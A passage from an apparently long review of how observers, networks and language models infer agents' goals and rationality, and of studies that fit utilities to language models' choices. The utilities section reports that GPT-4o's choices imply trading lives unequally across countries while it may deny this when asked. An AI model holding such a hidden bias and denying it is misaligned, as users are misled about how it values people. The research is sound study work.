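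Infants may therefore not expect what BIB scores as correct, which is to be more surprised by inefficient action from an efficient agent than from an inefficient one. The infants tested were not significantly more surprised. In earlier studies, infants had no particular expectation of an inefficient agent when an obstacle disappeared, but they expected it to act efficiently when a new obstacle blocked its way. BIB's test scenes change the number and position of the obstacles, and Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this may have led only some infants to expect efficiency.

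Infants showed a significant expectation in only two of the six tasks, one about the agent's goal and the other about the efficient agent. Across all six, an imaginary observer with no expectations matched the infants' looking times better than any of the three networks did. The clearest difference in the infants' favour was that, unlike the networks, they expected an agent to approach the same goal object after it had moved.

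### Did the training set cause the failure?

The most obvious explanation for the low scores is that the training episodes contained no inefficient agents, so the networks had no examples from which to learn that efficiency varies. ToMnet's results make this plausible, because when ToMnet trained on agents that dislike walking or can't see, it learned to recognise them.

BIB's training also does little to teach a network to use an agent's past actions. According to Gandhi and colleagues, only the episodes with two objects require this. In the others, a network can predict the agent's path from the current scene alone.

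In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) tested how the choice of training episodes affects their network, IRENE. IRENE turns each frame into a graph of what is in the scene and how those things are positioned relative to one another. A transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of a sequence to any other, then processes the agent's record. The researchers trained IRENE on every combination of the four kinds of episodes. When they used only episodes of agents choosing between two nearby objects, its average over the three efficiency tests fell by 39 points, to not far above chance. Adding the episodes in which agents walk around barriers restored the full score, so IRENE's expectation of efficiency came largely from training on examples of efficient navigation.

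However, the lack of inefficient agents in training can't be the whole explanation, because different networks trained on the same episodes got very different scores. The full version of IRENE scored 85.7 percent at telling the two records apart. Bortoletto and colleagues also tried versions with one component changed:

| Version of IRENE | Efficient path or the agent's old path | Efficient path or a wasteful one of equal duration | Efficient or inefficient record |
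|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Recurrent network reads the record | 97.3 | 99.9 | 52.4 |
| Graph shows only how adjacent things are placed | 31.7 | 37.6 | 99.7 |

Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered the score on the records to about chance. The original networks, also recurrent, had the same weakness, so part of the problem is probably how recurrent networks summarise a record. Gandhi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the preference task, where the test episodes have longer records than the training episodes.

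The last row is a reason to distrust high scores. This version told the records apart almost perfectly, but in the first two tests its surprise was usually higher for the efficient path than for the wasteful one, so it can't have succeeded by detecting efficiency. The barriers are also in different places in the two records, so a network could tell them apart without detecting that one agent wasted steps.

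The video transformer that Hein and Diepold (2023) tested in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* scored below 50 percent because its surprise at a wasteful path was usually higher when the agent had been wasteful before, which is the wrong direction. It scored 34.1 percent when they measured surprise by the largest error and 29.5 percent when they used the average error.

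Hein and Diepold found that the network's lowest layers responded differently to the records of the efficient and inefficient agents, but the differences almost disappeared in the higher layers, so its predictions for the two agents were nearly the same. They attribute the remaining difference to the network's greater uncertainty after an inefficient record, since its training included no inefficient agents. The shrinking difference across layers is better evidence of over-generalized efficiency than a score near 50 percent, because it shows that the network discards most of what distinguishes the agents.

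Hein and Diepold consider this result closer to the infants' expectations than to BIB's intended answer. But their test compared wasteful paths after two different records, while the infants saw two different paths after the same record.

A direct test would be to add inefficient agents to the training episodes without changing the network, but none of these groups did this. If the score rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100, the lack of such examples would be the main cause of the low score. If it stayed low, the cause would more likely be how the network processes the record.

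### A model that learns β for each agent

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), takes a different approach. Their model starts with the assumption that agents differ in efficiency and estimates the rationality parameter, β, separately for each one. It works as follows:

1. For a new agent, the model treats every object as equally likely to be the favourite and assumes that the agent is probably fairly efficient.
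2. It plans the cheapest route to each possible goal, which gives the Q-value of every step the agent could take.
3. It uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how probable the agent's actual steps are for each goal and for five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8.
4. It updates its beliefs about the agent's favourite object and β, and carries them over to the next trial.
5. In the test trial, it measures how much the agent's behaviour changes these beliefs and how improbable the agent's steps were.

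As an invented example, suppose β is either 0.8 or 0.2, and both values are equally likely at first. At each choice, the agent can take a direct step or one that wastes 2 units of effort. It takes the wasteful step 17 percent of the time if β is 0.8 and 40 percent of the time if β is 0.2. After eight direct steps, 0.8 is about 14 times as likely as 0.2, while after eight wasteful steps, 0.2 is about 1,000 times as likely as 0.8.

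The agent then takes five wasteful steps in the test. If its record was efficient, the probability that β is 0.8 falls from 93 percent to 15 percent. If its record was inefficient, that probability was already below 0.1 percent, so almost nothing changes. The path is therefore surprising only when the agent has an efficient record.

The model scored 96.6 percent at distinguishing the two records, compared with 73.8 percent for the best of the original networks. It also scored 99.7 percent on preferences, where none of those networks did better than chance. But Tan and colleagues had built a great deal into it:

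- the rules of the grid, including the cost of a straight or diagonal step
- a planner, the Boltzmann rule and the five possible values of β
- a rule that agents ignore objects they cannot reach
- exact positions of everything in the scene, taken from data files instead of the video

They also created 220 artificial episodes similar to those in the test, including implausible ones, to tune how the measures of surprise combine into a single score. They set part of the formula by hand. Bortoletto and colleagues chose not to compare their networks' scores with the Bayesian model's because the networks had no implausible examples to learn from and because the Bayesian model measures surprise differently.

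The model learned how efficient each agent was from only eight trials, but its designers had specified in advance that agents vary in efficiency and what form the variation takes. The efficiency tests contain only one object, so the model has no other goal that could explain a detour and would treat an agent that enjoys walking as inefficient. The assumption that the agent wants only the object allows the model to learn β. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind take more work to design, especially for realistic surroundings and complex goals.

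A similar contrast between Bayesian models and networks appeared in AGENT, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues published in 2021. AGENT also tests whether observers expect agents to pursue objects efficiently. Its designers checked the expected answers against adults' judgments and proposed a model that combines Bayesian inverse planning with a physics simulation. According to Tan and colleagues, networks with few built-in assumptions often failed on both benchmarks to generalise as people do.

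AGENT doesn't test the difference between rational and irrational agents, so it can't show whether an observer adjusts to an inefficient agent. Its training and test episodes are also more alike than BIB's. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT as well, but they found no published code for the benchmark or its models and could not reproduce them from the paper.

Giving a network even one useful concept can greatly reduce how much it has to learn from examples. Treger and Ullman (2025) showed this in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. Their networks had to predict that people and animals would follow an object to its new place, while things such as suitcases would repeat their earlier path. With 320 training examples, a network that received a label for each actor, "animate" or "non-animate", reached perfect accuracy.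 An otherwise identical network without the labels reached about 80 percent, and only 87 percent with four times as many examples. The labels didn't specify how each type of actor behaves, so the first network still had to learn that.

### Vision-language models

The BIB scores are now mainly of historical interest. The video transformer and two of the original networks had fewer than a million weights each and learned only from BIB's animations. Vision-language models are far larger and learn from huge collections of images and text, which include many descriptions of people making mistakes.

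Treger and Ullman tested eight of them on a version of Woodward's experiment with two toys. In 100 videos, a person or animal went to one of two objects, and the objects then swapped places. In another 100, a pendulum pushed a ball or another inanimate thing towards one of the objects before the swap. The models chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. Two hundred adults did the same, each for a single video. The table gives the percentage of expected answers for the newer model from each company:

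| Observer | Person or animal follows the object | Inanimate thing repeats its path |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

An observer has to treat agents and things differently to do well in both columns. Qwen 3.5 Plus distinguished them at least as well as the adults did. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that whatever had moved would repeat its path, while GPT-5.2 predicted more often than the adults that an inanimate thing would follow an object. The older model from each company scored between 35 and 53 percent on people and animals, so performance on this task changed a lot within a few versions. The "expected" answer is debatable, since a quarter of the adults did not choose it for people and animals.

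In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that these models were good at recognising intentions but poor at working out how a scene looks from another person's position. An observer with this weakness might mistake a sensible detour for a wasteful one when the agent can't see the shorter route. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a harder test, in which models had to infer the wearer's goal from 3,477 wearable-device recordings of everyday situations, collected from 348 people. Larger models did better, but the goals they proposed were relevant only 55 percent of the time.

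None of these three tests includes an agent with a record of wasting effort. To find out whether a vision-language model expects efficiency from such an agent, researchers would have to show the model both efficient and wasteful records, each followed by both an efficient and a wasteful path. They would also need to vary the barriers independently of the agent's efficiency, so that the model could not succeed just by using the barriers' locations.

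## How rational language models take people to be

Unlike networks trained only on grid-world videos, language models are trained on many accounts of people who gamble badly and regret it. Researchers have tested whether the models' predictions reflect such mistakes. In these tests, saying that a language model takes people to be rational means only that its predictions fit perfectly rational people better than they fit real people.

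### Predicting 9,831 choices between gambles

Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five language models which of two gambles a person would choose. They compared the models' answers with people's real choices in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Their standard of rationality was expected value, which is the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 60 percent chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so someone who maximises expected value takes it over a certain $5, though someone who dislikes risk may take the $5.

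These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

| Language model | With people's choices | With the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions. The reported errors suggest that both figures were calculated by counting each problem's answer as entirely one gamble or the other. If so, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 percent of problems, while the majority of people chose it in about 74 percent.

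This does not quite show that GPT-4o takes each person to be that rational. Suppose an observer believes that people pick the better gamble 74 percent of the time, but does not know which problems mislead them. This observer should guess that any one person will pick the better gamble, every time. A fairer test is to ask what percentage of people will choose each gamble, because a percentage can reflect uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also asked this, and GPT-4o's percentages still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value and only 0.58 with people's choices. The format of the question therefore explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

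### Edited text, step-by-step reasoning or the prompt?

Liu and colleagues suggest that language models get a mistaken impression of people from their training text because writers and editors remove errors and bad reasoning from books and articles before publication. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A test would have to compare models trained on edited and unedited text.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices. When it answered directly, these correlations were 0.28 and 0.48. Reasoning made the predictions much more rational and somewhat more accurate, so it can't have replaced a good understanding of people with a bad one.

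Liu and colleagues tested which of 18 theories of choice best fit GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model seemed to expect people to treat probabilities correctly most of the time, but ignored probabilities altogether in a minority of cases. When researchers fit the same theory to real people's choices, one part of the mixture usually treats probabilities correctly too, but the other distorts them along an S-shaped curve instead of ignoring them.

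The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally may calculate expected values. Liu and colleagues report no version without the phrase, but they did vary who was choosing. Giving the person an age and gender made almost no difference. Replacing the person with a monkey lowered GPT-4o's correlation with expected value to 0.87. The predictions for a monkey also matched people's real choices better than the predictions for a person did, raising the correlation from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices when the prompt described a less rational chooser.

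An appendix table seems to contradict the main result by giving GPT-4o's step-by-step correlation with expected value as 0.54. This is probably a copying error, because several of the table's numbers also appear in the next table, which lists correlations with people's choices.

### Inferring tastes from 47 choices

The same researchers also ran the test in reverse, from choices to preferences, using an experiment from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). That paper opens with the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If no other box has an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes them, but if hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

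Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. Half of the students saw choices between bags of candy, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks. The chosen option always included an item X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it.

The researchers compared these rankings with a model that adds up the value of everything in a bag, assumes the Boltzmann rule and inverts it with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each candy is worth 2 units with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise 1 unit, so X has an expected value of 1.4 before anyone chooses. Seeing a choice changes this as follows:

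| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Expected value of X |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, and another with B | 1.56 |

The choice in the top row is no evidence that the person likes X, because both bags contain it. In the next row, the person may have wanted A or simply more candy. Choosing a bag with only X is better evidence, especially when the person rejects two other bags.

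When the choices involved candy, the full model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. The correlation was 0.74 for a rule that used only how surprising each choice was. Jern and colleagues also tried a weighted list of ten simple features, such as the number of rejected bags, which averaged 0.77 on choices it had not been fitted to. When the choices involved shocks, the full model's correlation was 0.90, but for 21 of 39 students a single feature predicted the ranking at least as well as the model did, so many of them may have used a shortcut.

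Liu and colleagues had language models compare all 1,081 pairs of the 47 choices. They shuffled the colours and the order of the options so that a model could not rely on having been trained on the original study. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. Without that reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

Liu and colleagues conclude that both people and language models interpret choices as if the chooser were rational, but the rankings are weak evidence of how rational they take the chooser to be. When Jern and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann rule with one under which people choose a bag worth twice as much only twice as often, the correlation for candy was still 0.96. An observer who thinks people choose rather carelessly would therefore produce almost the same ranking as one who thinks they rarely make mistakes.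 In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly.

### Agreeing with people and mispredicting them

A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues describe, provides better evidence that people overestimate one another's rationality. People predicted that others would avoid or seek risks less than they really do, so the predictions were closer to expected value than the choices were. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in their 9,831 problems, so we don't know whether GPT-4o predicted them worse than an ordinary person would.

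If people and language models share this error, a model can agree with human judges and still mispredict human behaviour. Suppose a shop asks a language model whether customers will buy an extended warranty that costs more than the repairs it is likely to cover. The model calculates the expected value and predicts that few will. The managers agree, because they also expect customers to do this calculation. If half the customers then buy the warranty, the managers' agreement was not evidence for the prediction, because it came from the same mistaken assumption.

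Researchers often judge simulated people by whether they seem human to an observer, and this method has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues suggest training some models to meet people's expectations and others to reproduce what people do.

### Guessing numbers against students and experts

All five of these models date from 2024. A later study, which used a strategic game, included some models from 2025. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others reason the same way and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. A player's guess therefore depends on how many steps of reasoning the player expects from the others.

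In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 versions of this game, 50 times each, against opponents described in words. Other researchers had already run all 16 versions with people. Most of the models guessed lower than people had, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than people do.

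A guess below people's average isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the winning number is also below the average. This table adds the approximate winning number for four of the games, each with 18 players:

| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
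| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| Economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

GPT-4o guessed too high twice and too low once against students. Its guesses against game theorists averaged 5.9, which would be the best reply to opponents who average about 9, but the actual game theorists averaged 19. GPT-4o therefore overestimated the rationality of game theorists most clearly. Llama guessed far too high in every row, which would suit opponents who hardly reason at all.

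The models also seem to take descriptions of people too literally. When GPT-4o was told that its opponents were sad, it raised its average guess from 22 to 31, although sadness had little effect on real players. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, which complicates all of these results. In one explanation, Claude begins by describing itself as someone with a low score on a reasoning test. A low guess may therefore reflect the character a model is playing as well as its view of its opponents.

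The models' own play was far from perfect. When two players each try to guess two thirds of their average, the lower number always wins, so a guess of zero can't lose. GPT-4o's guesses in this game averaged 24 against students and 15 against experts.

The version published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often played "too smart" and lost, against both first-year students and experienced scientists. This may not hold in other games, since Alekseenko and colleagues cite one about requesting money in which language models were less sophisticated than people. People also seem to expect language models to be rational, judging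 by the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025).

### Training on human choices

A language model can learn to predict people's errors by training on their choices. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambling problems. The fine-tuned model predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for that purpose.

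Binz and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the original Llama and, in almost every experiment, better than the specialised models psychologists had designed. It still predicted well when the researchers changed a task's cover story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

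Critics doubt that Centaur works the way a mind does. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with an order to give a fixed answer. In some of these tests, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than psychologists' models did. It may therefore have relied on patterns in the sequence of choices instead of understanding the task.

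These objections don't undermine the finding that training on choices improves predictions of similar choices, but they make it risky to rely on Centaur in unfamiliar situations, where patterns from old experiments may not apply. Centaur also doesn't separate what people want from how well they choose. If it correctly predicts that someone will take a poor gamble, an observer still has to work out whether the person enjoys risk or has misjudged the odds.

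### Recognising a goal from a list of actions

Gambles and bags of candy involve a single choice, but an observer often has to infer a goal from a long series of actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested language models on this with four kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and between 10 and 100 percent of the agent's actions. It scored every goal and named the most likely one, or several if they tied.

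The comparison was a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For instance, anyone delivering a package by truck has to load it. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has completed.

| Observer | Right goal named, 10 percent of actions seen | Right goal named, all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 99% |
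| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS did better than the landmark program when few actions were observed, partly because the scoring counted an answer as right if it included the true goal, however many other goals it named. GPT-OSS named almost five goals on average, while the landmark program named only 1.3. When Gusmão and colleagues gave less credit for longer lists, the landmark program scored 39 percent and GPT-OSS scored 28 percent.

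GPT-4o barely improved when it saw more actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to combine the evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, when several did.

Surprisingly, the small GPT-OSS did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so reasoning could affect the scores only if the model did it before beginning its answer. GPT-OSS probably did much more of this early reasoning, since it produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. Asking for the explanation first might narrow the gap, but Gusmão and colleagues leave that for later work.

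Asking a language model directly saves an engineer from writing a landmark program, but in this test it was no more accurate once most of the actions were visible. The program was also faster, taking about 3 seconds per problem compared with 16 for GPT-5.4. None of the observed actions were errors, so the test can't show whether the models would recognise the goal of someone who makes mistakes. Some models had trouble even with missing actions. Qwen, for example, sometimes called an incomplete sequence impossible and refused to name a goal.

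### Having a language model write the agent model

A language model can also do the part of the work that it does well and leave the inference to another program. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built a system called LIRAS that works this way:

1. A language model reads a description of the situation and writes its rules as code, including the possible actions and their effects.
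2. It writes a model of the agent, with the goals it might have, what it can see and which costs and rewards are unknown.
3. It turns each picture into a list of what is in every square of the grid.
4. A Bayesian program assumes the Boltzmann rule and calculates how probable each goal, belief, reward or cost is, given the agent's moves.

With earlier models of this kind, a researcher had to write the rules for each new situation by hand. Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on two existing experiments, the food trucks on campus and the figure that crosses different terrains to collect packages. They added mazes with keys, doors and gems. The table gives correlations with people's average judgments. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model, for all of its language and vision.

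| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without the Bayesian program | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Liking for food trucks | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Difficulty of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Goal, if keys can open several doors | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
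| Goal, if keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Without the Bayesian program, Gemini had the same written rules and agent model but had to draw the conclusions itself. It did little better than with only the original pictures and text, so most of the gain came from the inference program. LIRAS's gain over o3, a much stronger reasoning model, was less consistent. It was well ahead on food trucks and packages, but o3 scored slightly higher on terrain and on one set of unusual keys.

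One maze shows how the written rules help. A player walks towards a key on the right. When each key could open only one door, people thought the player most likely wanted gem B. When a key could open every door of its colour, the same key also gave access to gem A, and people rated the two gems about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the language models on their own still favoured gem B.

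*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two video-language models, with no Bayesian program. One proposes up to five goals for a person in a video, and the other picks the goal that best explains what the person does. The paper reports up to 80 percent accuracy, which matches human performance and is 30 percent above the baseline. The system doesn't need a fixed list of goals, but it assumes the person isn't deceiving anyone or attempting the impossible.

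LIRAS works only in simple grids, and the researchers had to specify the possible actions. Its scores also measure agreement with human judges, so a model that overestimates people's rationality, as people themselves do, would not score lower for it. But its assumption about rationality is a separate, visible part of the program, whereas a language model's is hidden in its weights. A researcher who knew that an agent was impatient or forgetful could replace the Boltzmann rule with a planner with those faults, then check the inferences against what the agent wanted.

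## Inferring the preferences of AI systems from their choices

An observer can also try to infer the preferences of a language model, which is in some ways easier to study than a person. A researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times, and it will remember none of its earlier answers. If its weights are available, the researcher can also record its internal activity while it chooses. But most of its choices are only text, so the researcher has to find out whether they predict its other behavior.

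### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

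They then fitted a random utility model in which the value of each outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so the researchers fitted utilities to a first batch of pairs, then asked about pairs with similar means that had rarely come up.

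A best fit exists for any set of answers, even random ones. To find out whether the utilities meant anything, Mazeika and colleagues checked:

- how decisively a model chose when they swapped the order
- how often it preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x
- how well its fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit
- whether its utility for a gamble matched the average utility of the possible results

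Larger models did better on every measure. Random answers would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in under 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted the curve U = a log N + b to the utility of saving N lives in a given country. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. These ratios depend heavily on a, which measures how much the number of lives matters to the model, so a model that largely ignores the numbers can appear to have an extreme bias. For two countries with the same a and values of b that differ by 2.3, one life in the favoured country is worth 10 in the other if a is 1, and 100 if a is 0.5.

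### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, placed them after long extracts from programming tasks and relabelled the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated across these versions. But these correlations depend mostly on large differences in utility, such as that between a kayak and a child's life, so choices between closely matched outcomes could still change.

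The order of the options mattered most in these close cases. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities predict other choices much better. Averaging would also help if the models had a habit of picking one letter, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, a researcher who used only one order would record a strong preference where there was none.

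In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should still prefer a better version of that outcome. The table shows the share of cases in which a model's preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

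| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since a drop from 50 to 48 percent at any step counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues used another language model to confirm which versions were better, so some failures may reflect differences in what the models rate as desirable.

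Random error can produce some inconsistencies, because a model that is nearly indifferent between three outcomes will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random error was enough to explain such inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. If the same random error affects every option, and a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, then it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance allows, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

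This result doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows more random error for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A then beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 84 percent of the time, but A beats C only 69 percent of the time. The rule fails even though the means give a single ranking. A single ranking can't produce a cycle in which each option usually beats the next. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

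One proposal is that a model draws each answer from one of several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. For the car dilemmas, a method based on this proposal found the equivalent of one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers, 3.9 in GPT-OSS 20B's and 2.6 in people's. But it also found almost five in OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Several rankings may therefore reflect muddled knowledge as well as competing values.

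### From stated preferences to behaviour

Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predict some of its answers to other questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that utilities fitted to the choices of seven language models did not predict the models' effort. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. For a supposed competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts. In the main experiment, the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

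| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do well | Did not | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when urged to, and they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the promises had some effect. But the models worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked high. The rankings may still be meaningful, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity received the prize, but a researcher can't assume that a model will work towards whatever it ranks highest.

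In games, a model's choices have consequences but are harder to interpret. A model that cooperates may care about the other player, expect a favour in return or misjudge what the other player will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated preferences and errors together from three games about shared resources and risks. The preferences were weights on the model's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment. The possible errors included looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random. Preferences measured with 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. The split between preferences and errors still depends on the researchers' list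 of possible errors and their assumptions about what the model expected from its partner.

### Comparing beliefs, preferences and actions

If an agent walks into a wall, an observer who sees only the action can't tell whether it failed to notice the wall, wanted to hit it or made a slip. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by studying GPT-OSS 20B in a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. An earlier study of the same kind of task, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), had found that an agent's activations contained a rough map of its position and the goal.

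Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions as follows:

1. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations. Together these gave a probability for every possible state.
2. They separately asked the agent questions about the grid, such as whether the square to its left was a wall.
3. They used maximum-entropy IRL to infer how much the agent valued each state, assuming that it chose each move by the Boltzmann rule according to the value of the state it led to.
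4. They calculated how much value the agent lost by not taking the best action for its decoded beliefs.

The loss in step 4 is the belief–action gap:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

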